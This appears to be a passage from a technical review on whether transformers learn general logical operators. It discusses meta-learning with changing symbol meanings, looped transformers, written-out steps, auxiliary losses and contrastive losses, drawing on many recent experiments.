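Balancing the data did not produce a general NOT. Langedijk and colleagues used balanced data in their experiments with missing patterns, including the one where the ordinary transformer scored 18% on NOT before OR.

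### Passing a test by ignoring the change

A network can also pass a format test for the wrong reason. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to edit short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and both operations in that order, the network should write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

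The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer. Networks trained on only one order always gave the correct answer for the other order, but the intermediate step they wrote was always wrong because they followed the order from training. When the researchers replaced the alphabet shift with string reversal, which made the order matter, the networks got no answers right in the unfamiliar order.

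A test that changes the input but preserves the answer should therefore be paired with one that changes both. Swapping the arguments of OR should not change the truth value, but swapping those of "a implies b" sometimes should. The formulas that Langedijk and colleagues used contain no operator for which order matters, so a network that ignored the order of arguments could still do well on the mirrored formulas.

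Zhao and colleagues varied the task, the length and the format. Their networks scored 100% on questions like those in training and 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations. Networks trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, because they added or dropped letters to reach four.

The researchers tested the effect of format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. When they altered 5% of the tokens, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model they had fine-tuned on the task, fell from 100% to 32%. At 30%, it fell to 1%. But many of these changes alter the problem. Deleting a letter from APPL gives APL, which has a different correct answer, and an unknown symbol cannot be shifted because it has no place in the alphabet. Changes to the letters and operation names lowered accuracy more than changes to other tokens, as one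 would expect if the noise removed information that the network needed. These results are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut based on format.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on the average loss in a test:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a sampling error,

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If a test uses only lengths or combinations absent from training, the distributions do not overlap and Δ is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible loss, so it allows a network to fail but does not predict that it will.

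The experiments are better evidence than the bound, but they mostly show the effects of very narrow training data. Networks quickly learned an unseen combination once it made up only about 0.015% of the data used for further training.

### The same question with different numbers

Large pretrained models have much more varied training data, but some have also been sensitive to details that should not matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a short puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

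The researchers made four versions of a problem with different numbers, none above 7, and gave each version to a model at least 30 times. The versions have different answers, so they differ in more than format, but they require the same reasoning. A 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another, with all three prompt styles the researchers used.

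One control question asked how many girls there are in total, which also requires adding 1 to M. The models answered the control questions correctly for all four sets of numbers, so their failures were not caused by an inability to read the numbers, add them or count Alice as a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same problem structure each time.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, which write out long solutions before answering, did better on average, but their scores still varied widely between versions. All the models named here came out by early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. The method is still useful if the questions are new. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on puzzles of this kind raised its performance from zero to strong across the versions, so a published puzzle stops being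 a good test once it enters the training data.

### Giving symbols a new meaning each time

In ordinary training, the symbol # might always mean OR, and the network can lower its loss by storing OR's truth table in its weights. Suppose instead that training consists of many short episodes, and # means OR in one, XOR in the next, and AND in a third. Each episode includes worked examples of the symbol's current meaning. A stored table for # would be wrong in most episodes, so the network can do well only by using the examples in its input.

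Researchers call this *meta-learning* because training rewards the network for learning new tasks from examples. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) introduced the method that recent work of this kind mainly follows. The paper responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the systematic ability to recombine what they know.

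Lake and Baroni generated a new random grammar for every episode. The network received some instructions in an invented language, each with the sequence of symbols it stood for, and had to produce the sequence for a new instruction made from the same words. The researchers gave a similar task to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then answered 10 questions. People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. The best of ten networks did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers, and 100% of the time when they took its most likely answer.

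The network matched people closely partly because the researchers had included typical human errors in its training answers, at about the rate people made them. The 100% score is better evidence that the network could combine the words systematically.

Training has to include questions that require new combinations as well as new meanings. Lake and Baroni also trained a network on episodes in which the meanings changed but the question always repeated one of the worked examples, so the network could answer by copying. This network predicted people's answers only a little better than a baseline that chose symbols at random.

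Lake and Baroni also applied the method to two established tests of language understanding, shuffling the meanings of words during training. Error rates fell below 1% on new words and new word combinations. But they were 100% when one test required longer output sequences and when the other used three kinds of new, more complex sentence structure. In a simpler setting, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports good performance on new pairings of colours and animals after meta-learning.

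Two replies dispute how much Lake and Baroni established. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a neural network could be systematic. They objected that nothing about such networks makes them systematic, and a training method would answer that objection only if it reliably made them so. The reply gives several examples in which the meta-trained network fails to combine what it has learned.

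*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports failures on problems from the training distribution, after arbitrary changes of symbols, and with different grammars. The failures with changed symbols are the most surprising, because this training was meant to make the choice of symbol irrelevant. The reply attributes the weakness to the method's extreme sensitivity to details of the training episodes.

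### A circuit that rearranges its input

A network trained in this way does not need to store any particular function. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a small transformer, with two layers for reading and two for writing, on 10,000 episodes. It was 94% accurate on new ones. An episode might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give the example

B S D = pink blue pink.

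The function S thus outputs its right argument, then its left, then its right again. The question might be A S B, for which the answer is "blue red blue". The researchers traced the computation through the attention heads and found three steps:

1. *Unbind.* The circuit links each colour in the example to a position, which gives the pattern right, left, right.
2. *Rebind.* It links the colours in the question to the same positions, with red on the left and blue on the right.
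3. *Produce.* It follows the pattern and writes the colour that is now in each position.

To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two arguments inside the network. The main output head then attended to the colour expected after the swap, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Random shuffling did not have this systematic effect. The network still answered many questions correctly after the swap because other heads do similar work.

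Probes could not identify from the network's activations which function it was applying. This fits the rest of the evidence, since the circuit can read the pattern from the example each time and apply it to any arguments. The circuit is more general than a stored table because it handles new colours and new functions with the same few steps.

However, the circuit depends on the notation. In training, the function symbol always came second, as in A S B. When the researchers moved it to the front, as in S A B, accuracy fell to chance. Training had varied the symbols' meanings but kept their positions fixed, and the network had learned to rely on those positions.

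The circuit also cannot compute most logical operators, because it only rearranges and repeats the values its arguments stand for. NOT 1 and 1 XOR 1 both equal 0, but neither has a 0 among its arguments to copy. Tang and colleagues distinguish this kind of rearrangement from fixed transformations such as addition, which networks often carry out in their feed-forward layers.

### Learning XOR from letters

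Another experiment with changing symbols comes closer to logic. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on *groups*. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as addition modulo 5. The rule must satisfy certain laws, which imply that combining an element with different partners always gives different results. XOR on bits is also a group.

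Each training sequence contained up to 200 facts such as "ab = c", and the network had to predict the results. The researchers assigned letters to elements at random for every sequence. With 16 letters, there are about 519 million ways to label a group of eight elements, so memorising that ab = c would be pointless.

The training groups were addition modulo 3 to 10 and the symmetries of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. After training, the network was almost perfect on three unfamiliar groups of eight elements, even for facts it could not copy from earlier in the sequence. One of these groups is bitwise XOR on three-bit numbers, so the network had learned to fill in an XOR table from examples without training on XOR.

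It did not do this by computing XOR on bits, since its input contained only letters. Todd and colleagues found several mechanisms, each of which uses a property that groups share:

- **Copying.** If "ab = c" has already appeared, the network repeats c. It also copies from "ba = c".
- **Identity.** If "dc = c" has appeared, d leaves other elements unchanged, so "dp" must be p.
- **Cancellation.** The network lists the letters that belong to the group and rules out those that cannot be the answer.

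For example, suppose a group contains p, q, r and s, and the sequence includes rp = r, rq = s and rr = p. Each result can appear only once in r's row of the table, so rs must be q. This answer is correct if the letters stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the operation is XOR, but it can be found without using either fact.

Cancellation would fail on AND because it would conclude from 0 AND 0 = 0 that 0 AND 1 must be 1, when the correct answer is 0. All the training groups obey the cancellation law, so the network could rely on it during training without penalty. The mechanism works across names and groups, but not for every logical operator. It can also work on tables that obey the same law but are not groups, where the network reached 100% accuracy when cancellation left only one possible answer.

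Copying is a clearer example of how a shortcut can remain. Todd and colleagues tested the main copying head on groups where ab and ba can differ, using sequences that included the swapped fact. The letter the head promoted most was correct only 32.5% of the time, and in 97% of cases the head promoted the letter it was attending to. These figures describe only that head, and other components can correct its output before the network gives its final answer.

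Random letters removed the benefit of memorising facts, but copying could still answer about 80% of the training questions. The researchers could reduce that share by putting more groups into each sequence, which made repeated facts rarer. Networks trained on such sequences had a higher training loss but tended to do better on facts they could not copy. This supports the idea that a network is less likely to depend on a shortcut if the shortcut works less often in training.

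The network was weakest at chaining several results. Suppose the sequence gives gh = y, xg = f and fh = z. Then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z. On questions that test this, the network scored 60% with 50 facts in the sequence and 40% with 200. With 50 facts, it scored at least 97% on the tests of copying, identity and cancellation. The ability to chain results also appeared last in training and varied widely between networks of different sizes. Of these tasks, chaining is the closest to applying NOT to the output of OR, and changing the letters helped it least.

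### Why robustness to format is not enough

A network can be robust to changes in variable names and still lack a general operator. With five variables, there are 20 formulas of the form NOT (x OR y) in which x and y are different. Renaming variables and swapping arguments can turn any of them into any other, so a network that is insensitive to both changes must treat all 20 the same way and has only one case to learn. If training never puts NOT before OR, that case is still missing, because varying the names turns these formulas only into one another, never into a formula from the training data.

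Varying the operator symbols could do more, provided the input defines them. If # can stand for many different truth tables, the network has to learn to apply NOT to a result it read from a table. That should make it less likely to learn a separate NOT for each operator. A fair experiment would have to hold out every episode in which NOT comes before a symbol defined as OR. Giving each operator a new but fixed name is a much weaker change, and it had no consistent effect in the earlier experiment with chains of two operators.

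Even changing the meanings in every episode may not be enough. Willkomm and colleagues studied a transformer trained on small languages, each with new words and meanings, and it still failed on chains that alternated two functions.

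## Do recurrence and written-out steps lead to general procedures?

Recurrence and written-out steps can let a small network handle inputs longer than those it trained on, but usually only slightly longer unless the researchers also supply much of the procedure.

An ordinary transformer needs a separate copy of a rule in each layer that applies it. Suppose it evaluates NOT (NOT (NOT a)) from the inside out, with one NOT per layer. If the training formulas never contain more than two NOTs in a row, training doesn't teach the third layer the rule.

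A *looped* transformer uses the same weights in every layer. It applies a single function F over and over,

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ),

where hₜ stands for all the activations after t passes. If F learns to carry out one step of a chain, a longer chain needs only more passes. Sharing weights makes this solution available, but training may not find it. The activations change from pass to pass, so F can still do one thing early on and something else later.

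### Twelve layers, or one layer twelve times

Zhang and colleagues compared BERT and ALBERT on LEGO, the task of following shuffled assignments such as b = −a. BERT has 12 layers with separate weights, while ALBERT applies one layer 12 times. Every input contained a complete chain of 12 variables, numbered 0 to 11, but the training loss counted only variables 0 to 5. Because both networks trained on full-length inputs, unfamiliar positions could not explain a failure on the later variables.

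BERT did slightly better than chance on variable 6 and failed on the rest. ALBERT was nearly perfect on variables 6 and 7 and above chance on variable 8. It also got variable 6 right as soon as it had fitted the supervised variables, whereas BERT's accuracy on that variable rose slowly and only afterwards. ALBERT's timing is consistent with a network that has learned one step and can repeat it.

ALBERT also has far fewer weights than BERT, which could explain its advantage. To check, the researchers trained a much narrower BERT with about as many weights as ALBERT. The narrower BERT could not learn even the supervised variables, and its accuracy on variable 2 was still near 50% after 200 passes through the data. The control is imperfect because a narrower network also has less room for its activations, but it shows that having few weights is not enough by itself.

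The researchers then trained probes to read each variable's value after each layer. If a network resolves one variable per layer, the layer at which a value becomes readable should rise in a straight line along the chain. ALBERT's results were closer to a straight line than BERT's, but not exactly straight. Networks also seemed to need fewer layers than there were variables in the chain, which counts against a simple loop that resolves one variable per layer.

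In a true loop, extra passes should change nothing once the chain is resolved. To encourage ALBERT to learn such a loop, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of passes at random between 6 and 12 during training and always used 12 in the test. ALBERT then extrapolated further.

BERT also improved when it started from weights pretrained on ordinary text. It did just as well when arbitrary symbols replaced "=" and "−", so the gain didn't come from knowing what those symbols mean. Following a chain of assignments requires linking identical symbols and linking neighbouring ones, and the pretrained network already had attention heads that did each. When the researchers trained two heads per layer of a new BERT to imitate these patterns on random symbols, it also extrapolated much better than an ordinary new BERT, though it had never trained on text. Separate layers can therefore carry a procedure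 further if attention already moves information between the right symbols.

On a harder version of LEGO, in which each step applies one of the six symmetries of a triangle and the order of the steps matters, none of these methods enabled a network to handle more than one variable beyond those it had trained on.

### An early shortcut that persists

A general procedure should also make it easier to learn a new task with the same structure. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, tested this with the reflections of a triangle. Reflecting a triangle twice in the same axis restores it, so each of the three reflections gives a task with the same flip-flop structure as the minus sign but different symbols. They trained BERT and ALBERT on the three tasks in turn, using chains of four variables, and tested them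 on chains of six.

Both networks learned the first task perfectly up to the fourth variable. On the fifth and sixth variables, BERT's accuracy stayed near chance (50%), while ALBERT generalised and improved with each new task. BERT gained less from its earlier training, and in one of four runs it failed to learn the later tasks at all.

After both networks trained on a new task, however, their accuracy on the previous ones fell to almost zero. Mixing in 1% of the old training examples prevented nearly all of this loss. A general operator has to work in any notation. ALBERT may have learned a reusable loop, but without the old examples it could apply the loop only to the latest set of symbols.

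Redman and colleagues looked for the loop in smaller versions of ALBERT and BERT, with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT's later layers, each assignment attended mostly to the one before it, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, all the assignments attended to the same symbol in the first one, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shortcut. They acknowledge that attention patterns do not prove that ALBERT runs a loop. Researchers could test this with activation patching, by changing the value at one assignment and checking whether the change spreads along the chain.

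The last experiment used three tasks that shared a value, so that a single chain could combine steps from all of them. The small ALBERT's accuracy on the fifth variable of these combined chains depended on its training:

| Training of the small ALBERT | Accuracy on combined chains |
|---|---|
| Three tasks in turn | about 35% |
| Three tasks in turn, with old examples mixed in | nearly 60% |
| Combined chains from the start | about 85% |

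Redman and colleagues also tried a gradual schedule, in which each stage combined new material with the old and the last stage was the full combined task. ALBERT did about as well this way as when it trained on combined chains from the start, but BERT did worse. The researchers conclude that BERT's first solution had become entrenched. The order of training mattered, but the only evidence that this first solution was a shortcut is the attention patterns and the failure on longer chains.

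Recurrence helps a network repeat a step only after the network has learned it. Langedijk and colleagues trained an LSTM, which is recurrent, and it still scored only 25% on NOT before OR.

### Writing down each step

A transformer can also loop through its own output by using a *scratchpad*, where it writes intermediate results before its answer and reads them back as input. For the parity of 10110, it would write "odd, odd, even, odd, odd" instead of only the final "odd". This replaces one hard mapping, from a whole string to its parity, with a series of easy ones. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the next bit, so each step has only four possible cases, the rows of XOR's truth table.

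The network has to read its written states back. The ordinary parity networks that Liu and colleagues trained had a correct label at every position, but they still failed on unfamiliar counts of 1s. They could not read their earlier answers, so they had to work out each one from the bits. Even with a scratchpad, a network could ignore the written states and keep counting, so Liu and colleagues added a *recency bias*, which reduces attention to distant symbols. The transformer then had perfect accuracy on parity at every frequency of 1s they tested and on longer strings, as an LSTM did. It also generalised to longer sequences on a bracket-matching task. However, it loses the shortcut's speed advantage, because it needs one sequential step per symbol.

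A network can also write out steps without using them. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to edit strings of letters, and the transformers sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result and then the right answer.

In other tasks, written steps have improved generalisation without making it perfect. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers from scratch on two problems. For the first, the models had to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. They trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10. For the second, they had to count the routes along a path with some forbidden positions, with training lengths of 20 and 40 and a test length of 30.

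| Task | Training | Familiar lengths (%) | New length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | Answers only | 97 | 14 |
| Increasing subsequence | Written steps | 99.5 | 75 |
| Counting routes | Answers only | 83 | 21 |
| Counting routes | Written steps | 100 | 81 |

The comparison may understate the benefit, because networks that wrote steps also had to get the intermediate results right. Training on up to 10 million examples without steps raised accuracy on the new lengths to only about 30%. Wang and colleagues say the steps help because a problem of unfamiliar length breaks down into steps like those in training. Keeping only 30% to 50% of the steps lowered accuracy on the new lengths. The new lengths all lie between two training lengths, so the results are weak evidence about longer problems.

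### Tiny transformers with and without traces

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested generalisation both between familiar cases and beyond them. Their transformers had four layers and about a million weights. Each input was a sequence of 32 nested pairs of brackets representing a set of trees, with inner pairs as the children of outer ones. In one task, the network had to write the opening brackets on the path to the deepest point, so the answer for ({})() is ({. In the other task, it had to find the largest group of siblings without children.

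Half the networks learned from inputs and answers only. The other half also learned to write a *trace*, in which they remove brackets that cannot be part of the answer. For ({})(), they remove the last pair and leave ({}). The researchers held out certain depths or group sizes from training and tested the networks on those. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

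| Values held out | Deepest path, no trace | Deepest path, trace | Largest group, no trace | Largest group, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 97.8 |
| Two blocks | 94.6 | 98.7 | 76.9 | 97.3 |
| Every second value | 98.5 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

When the held-out values fell between familiar ones, traces helped more across wide gaps than across narrow ones. The largest gain came on the largest-group task with the highest values held out, where accuracy rose from 23.9% to 62.2%. Even with traces, accuracy on the highest values stayed below 70% in both tasks. With the lowest values held out, traces made the deepest-path task harder. The trace removes everything except the path, so a path of 24 brackets requires eight removals and a path of eight requires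 24. A network trained only on deep trees therefore has to write much longer traces for shallow trees, which are otherwise easier.

Valle and Reid also replaced the content of the traces with dots to test whether the extra symbols alone caused the gain. Accuracy on the deepest path fell below 10% for every pattern. The content clearly matters, but networks with dots did far worse than networks with no trace, so the dots must have caused a separate difficulty.

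Randomly skipping 15% of the steps during training improved accuracy on the deepest path for every pattern, whereas Wang and colleagues found that dropping at least half of the steps did harm. The tasks differ, but one plausible explanation is that a network learns from occasional gaps to handle steps of different sizes, while large gaps require it to learn the hard mapping that the steps were meant to replace.

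### A running sum for multiplication

Intermediate supervision can help even if the network never writes out the steps. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, both this network and a 12-layer version got fewer than 1% of the products right, although about 80% of the individual digits were correct. The networks learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle.

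Those middle digits depend on many products at once. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, a single running sum ĉₖ contains everything needed for digit k:

ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁ / 10⌋.

The last term is the carry from the previous digit, and the digit itself is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10. For 12 × 34, this gives:

| k | Products | Carry | Running sum | Digit |
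|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten products.

Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output ĉₖ. They added its error to the ordinary loss:

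total loss = ordinary loss + λ × mean of (prediction − ĉₖ)²,

where λ sets how much the extra term counts. The same two-layer network now got 99% of the products right. The *auxiliary loss*, as such an extra term is called, gave gradient descent a reason to collect the products that the middle digits need.

Another method reached 100% accuracy by training the network to write out the whole calculation, then removing eight symbols of it after each pass through the data until only the answer remained. The network still followed a procedure after it stopped writing the steps. The researchers found that its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieves the ones it needs.

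Both results come from new multiplications of the same size as those in training, so they don't show that either network could multiply longer numbers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their running sum is specific to multiplication.

### A transformer that evaluates formulas of any depth

The most complete success on logic comes from Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. Their looped transformer evaluates fully bracketed formulas made of 0, 1, NOT, AND and OR. Each pass evaluates the most deeply nested parts:

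1. The network counts +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one. The running total shows which parts are deepest.
2. It separates those parts so that they cannot affect one another.
3. Attention adds up the symbols in each part. For (1 OR 0), the total is one 1, one 0 and one OR.
4. The feed-forward part looks up the value. It needs only eight cases, two for NOT and three each for AND and OR, because the order of the arguments does not matter.
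5. The value replaces that part of the formula, and everything else stays the same.

The formula ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) becomes 1 AND 1 after one pass and 1 after the second.

The researchers first built a 280-weight version by hand, training only the feed-forward part on the eight cases. They proved that it is correct for formulas of any depth, because each pass preserves the formula's value and reduces its depth by one. A formula of depth d therefore becomes a single truth value after d passes. The proof does not establish whether training can find such a solution.

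They then trained the same design from random weights on every formula of depth 1 and 2. Nine of ten runs converged. The trained networks were correct on all the test formulas, 100 at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest with 7,441 symbols. The networks learned which symbols to count as brackets, which symbols to combine, and the truth tables of the operators. The researchers fixed the rest, including the running total, the selection of the deepest parts, the replacement of each part by its value, and the rounding that keeps every value exact. They also set the number of training passes to the depth of the formula. The training targets contained the final answer but no intermediate values.

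Ito and colleagues also trained ordinary looped transformers on the same formulas. With three ways of representing position, the runs that fitted the training data were at least 98% accurate at depth 2 but only 50% to 61% accurate at depth 3, where guessing would give 50%. This happened even though the researchers specified the number of passes. Sharing weights was therefore not enough for the transformers to learn a reusable step from such shallow formulas.

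The successful design should also handle NOT applied to an OR, even if training left that combination out. The network reduces a OR b to a 0 or a 1 before it applies NOT, so it cannot treat NOT (a OR b) differently from any other negation. Ito and colleagues did not test this because their training data included every combination of two operators.

This generality depends on the notation and the operators. The network relies on counting brackets, so it could not evaluate the bracket-free formulas that Langedijk and colleagues used. It also adds up the symbols in each part, which loses their order, so it could not learn "a implies b", where swapping the arguments can change the answer.

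### Did the network find the procedure?

One can object that the researchers in these experiments supplied the procedure and training only filled in the details. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) reports an extreme case. The input is a grid that already contains the product of every pair of bits from two binary numbers. A small network with 321 weights repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours, moving the products into one column and passing on the carries. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it gave the right answer in every test, up to 4,096 bits. But Wei had supplied the grid, the correct result of each training step, the parity of every cell, and rounding after each pass.

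The objection is right about what such results can prove. They are not evidence that ordinary training discovers general procedures, and the amount supplied varies a lot:

| Experiment | Supplied | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT on LEGO | Shared layers | The step and how to repeat it |
| Parity with a scratchpad | Every state and a preference for recent symbols | The rule for one step |
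| Multiplication with a running sum | The quantity to compute for each digit | How to compute it |
| Looped formula evaluator | The order of evaluation and how to replace each part | Which symbols matter and the truth tables |
| Multiplication on a grid | The layout and every training step | The local update rule |

ALBERT received the least help and generalised only to problems with two or three more variables than those in its training, while the two networks with the most help generalised furthest. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that networks learn a single step from training more easily than they learn to organise steps into a procedure.

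Supplying the steps did not guarantee success either. Wei gave the same grid and training steps to five other networks, including two transformers. All five learned to predict single training steps perfectly, but they failed on larger numbers when they had to repeat the step. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid.

Whether a network has a general operator depends on what it computes, not on where the procedure came from. The origin matters more for how useful the remedy is. Shared layers and a preference for recent symbols require no knowledge of the operator, so researchers can try them on tasks they do not know how to solve. A running sum or a complete trace requires someone to know the procedure already, unless the network can discover useful steps through rewards for correct answers.

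## Would a contrastive loss favour general operators?

A contrastive loss could favour general operators, but only if no surface cue in the training pairs separates matching formulas from non-matching ones. Networks trained with contrastive losses have also learned shortcuts when such a cue existed. No published experiment seems to have tested the idea on held-out combinations of logical operators.

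A *contrastive loss* pulls the representations of matched inputs together and pushes those of unmatched inputs apart. Unlike an ordinary loss, which depends only on the answers, it also depends on how the network represents each formula. Suppose two formulas are matched whenever they apply the same operation, even if they share no symbols, and unmatched whenever they apply different operations, even if their symbols are identical. To lower the loss, the network must then represent each formula by its operation rather than by its names or notation.

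### The InfoNCE loss

A widely used contrastive loss is InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)) ]

- The *anchor* is the input under comparison, the *positive* is an input that should match it, and the m *negatives* are inputs that should not.
- An *encoder*, usually most of the network, turns each input into a vector of length 1.
- s₊ is the similarity between the anchor's vector and the positive's, and s₁ to sₘ are the anchor's similarities to the negatives. Each is a dot product, which is 1 for identical vectors and −1 for opposite ones.
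- τ is the *temperature*, a positive number that the researcher sets. At a low temperature, the negatives most similar to the anchor dominate the loss.

The loss is small when the positive scores well above every negative.

For example, let the anchor be a # b, in an input that defines # as OR. The positive is c @ e, where @ also means OR. The only negative is a # b with # meaning AND. An encoder that represents the operator might give the positive a similarity of 0.9 and the negative 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, its loss is −log(e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0.2)), or about 0.18. An encoder that represents the surface form would reverse these similarities, and its loss would be about 1.78. Training should therefore favour encoding the operator.

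This advantage depends on both the positive and the negative. A positive with the same symbols could be b # a, and a negative with new symbols could be c @ e with @ meaning AND. If the surface encoder gives 0.9 to familiar symbols and 0.1 to new ones, the four possible choices give these losses:

| Positive | Negative | Operator encoder | Surface encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols | Same symbols | 0.18 | 1.78 |
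| New symbols | New symbols | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Same symbols | Same symbols | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Same symbols | New symbols | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An encoder that cannot tell the positive from the negative has a loss of 0.69. In the last row, the negative differs from the anchor in both its symbols and its operation, and the surface encoder does as well as the operator encoder. If the surface encoder scored the positive 1 and the negative 0, its loss would be 0.13, lower than the operator encoder's.

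An encoder can easily satisfy a contrastive loss with a shortcut. *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions* (2026) describes a contrastive loss for differential equations in which the positives come from swapping the arguments of additions and multiplications, and the negatives are the other equations in the batch. A swap leaves the list of symbols unchanged, while most other equations will have a different list, so an encoder could do well by encoding only that list. *Neuro-Symbolic Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Inference* (2025) describes a safer design, with positives that substitute terms from another domain and a specially constructed negative for each anchor.

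Even the best pairs only require the network to recognise an operation. It could represent a # b as "an OR" without being able to compute an OR. The contrastive loss therefore has to accompany an ordinary loss on the answers, and the network has to use the shared representation to produce those answers.

### Why a low loss is not enough

A network can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss and still ignore a feature that matters. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) call this *feature suppression* in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* An encoder suppresses a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution for every value of the feature. They prove that, for any single feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes its values, and both reach the minimum loss. The proof covers an idealised case with unlimited negatives and independent,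 evenly distributed features.

To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the comparisons harder, with a lower temperature or more similar negatives, improved how the encoders represented shape and texture but made their representation of colour worse.

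A second result explains this trade-off. If the anchor, positive and negatives all have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the idealised loss suppresses that feature. This partly supports the hypothesis, because researchers can remove a surface cue by holding it constant. But the encoder also suppresses useful information that stays constant. If all the formulas in each comparison contain the same variables, the loss does not reward the encoder for recording which variables they are, although the network may need to include them in its answer. Similarly, if every formula starts with NOT, the encoder can drop the NOT.

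In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added a unique number to each photograph and to its captions as a deliberate shortcut, then trained models to match photographs with captions. VSE++, a small model trained from scratch, had perfect scores when the test items also had numbers and scored zero when they did not. CLIP, a large pretrained model, also had perfect scores with the numbers, but without them it did worse than before this training.

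When Bleeker and colleagues added the numbers to only the photographs or only the captions, so that they were useless for matching, CLIP's accuracy did not fall and VSE++'s fell only slightly. This suggests that the numbers did not do harm simply by making the photographs or captions harder to read. When the numbers were on both, accuracy fell further as they identified more of the pairs in a batch. The researchers tried two remedies. One was a method from Robinson and colleagues that alters the encoded vectors during training to make the features the model already relies on less helpful. The other required the model to reconstruct a representation of the whole caption. Both helped, but the models still performed worse than those trained without numbers.

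### Better positives and negatives

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that kept the loss and changed the negatives. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a maze. They wanted the distance between the vectors for two positions to reflect the number of moves between those positions. In the standard method, the positive is a later position from the same game and the negatives come from other games. Each game has its own maze, so the network could tell positives from negatives by the walls. It did so with almost 100% accuracy, but its distances corresponded poorly to the number of moves.

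Ziarko and colleagues then took several pairs from each game, so that some negatives had the same walls as the anchor and differed only in when they occurred. In the ideal version of this method, every negative shares the anchor's context C, which here means the walls. If a position X already reveals its context, the training objective is a lower bound on

I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C),

where X₊ is the later position and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Raising this bound favours information about later positions and penalises information about the walls.

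The new distances matched the number of moves much better. In four of the five puzzles, a program that always moved to the position closest to the goal solved nearly every case without search. It solved every Rubik's Cube, though it needed about 400 moves on average, when 26 are always enough. In Sokoban, it usually failed without search, probably because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For logical formulas, the equivalent negatives would have the same symbols as the anchor but a different operation.

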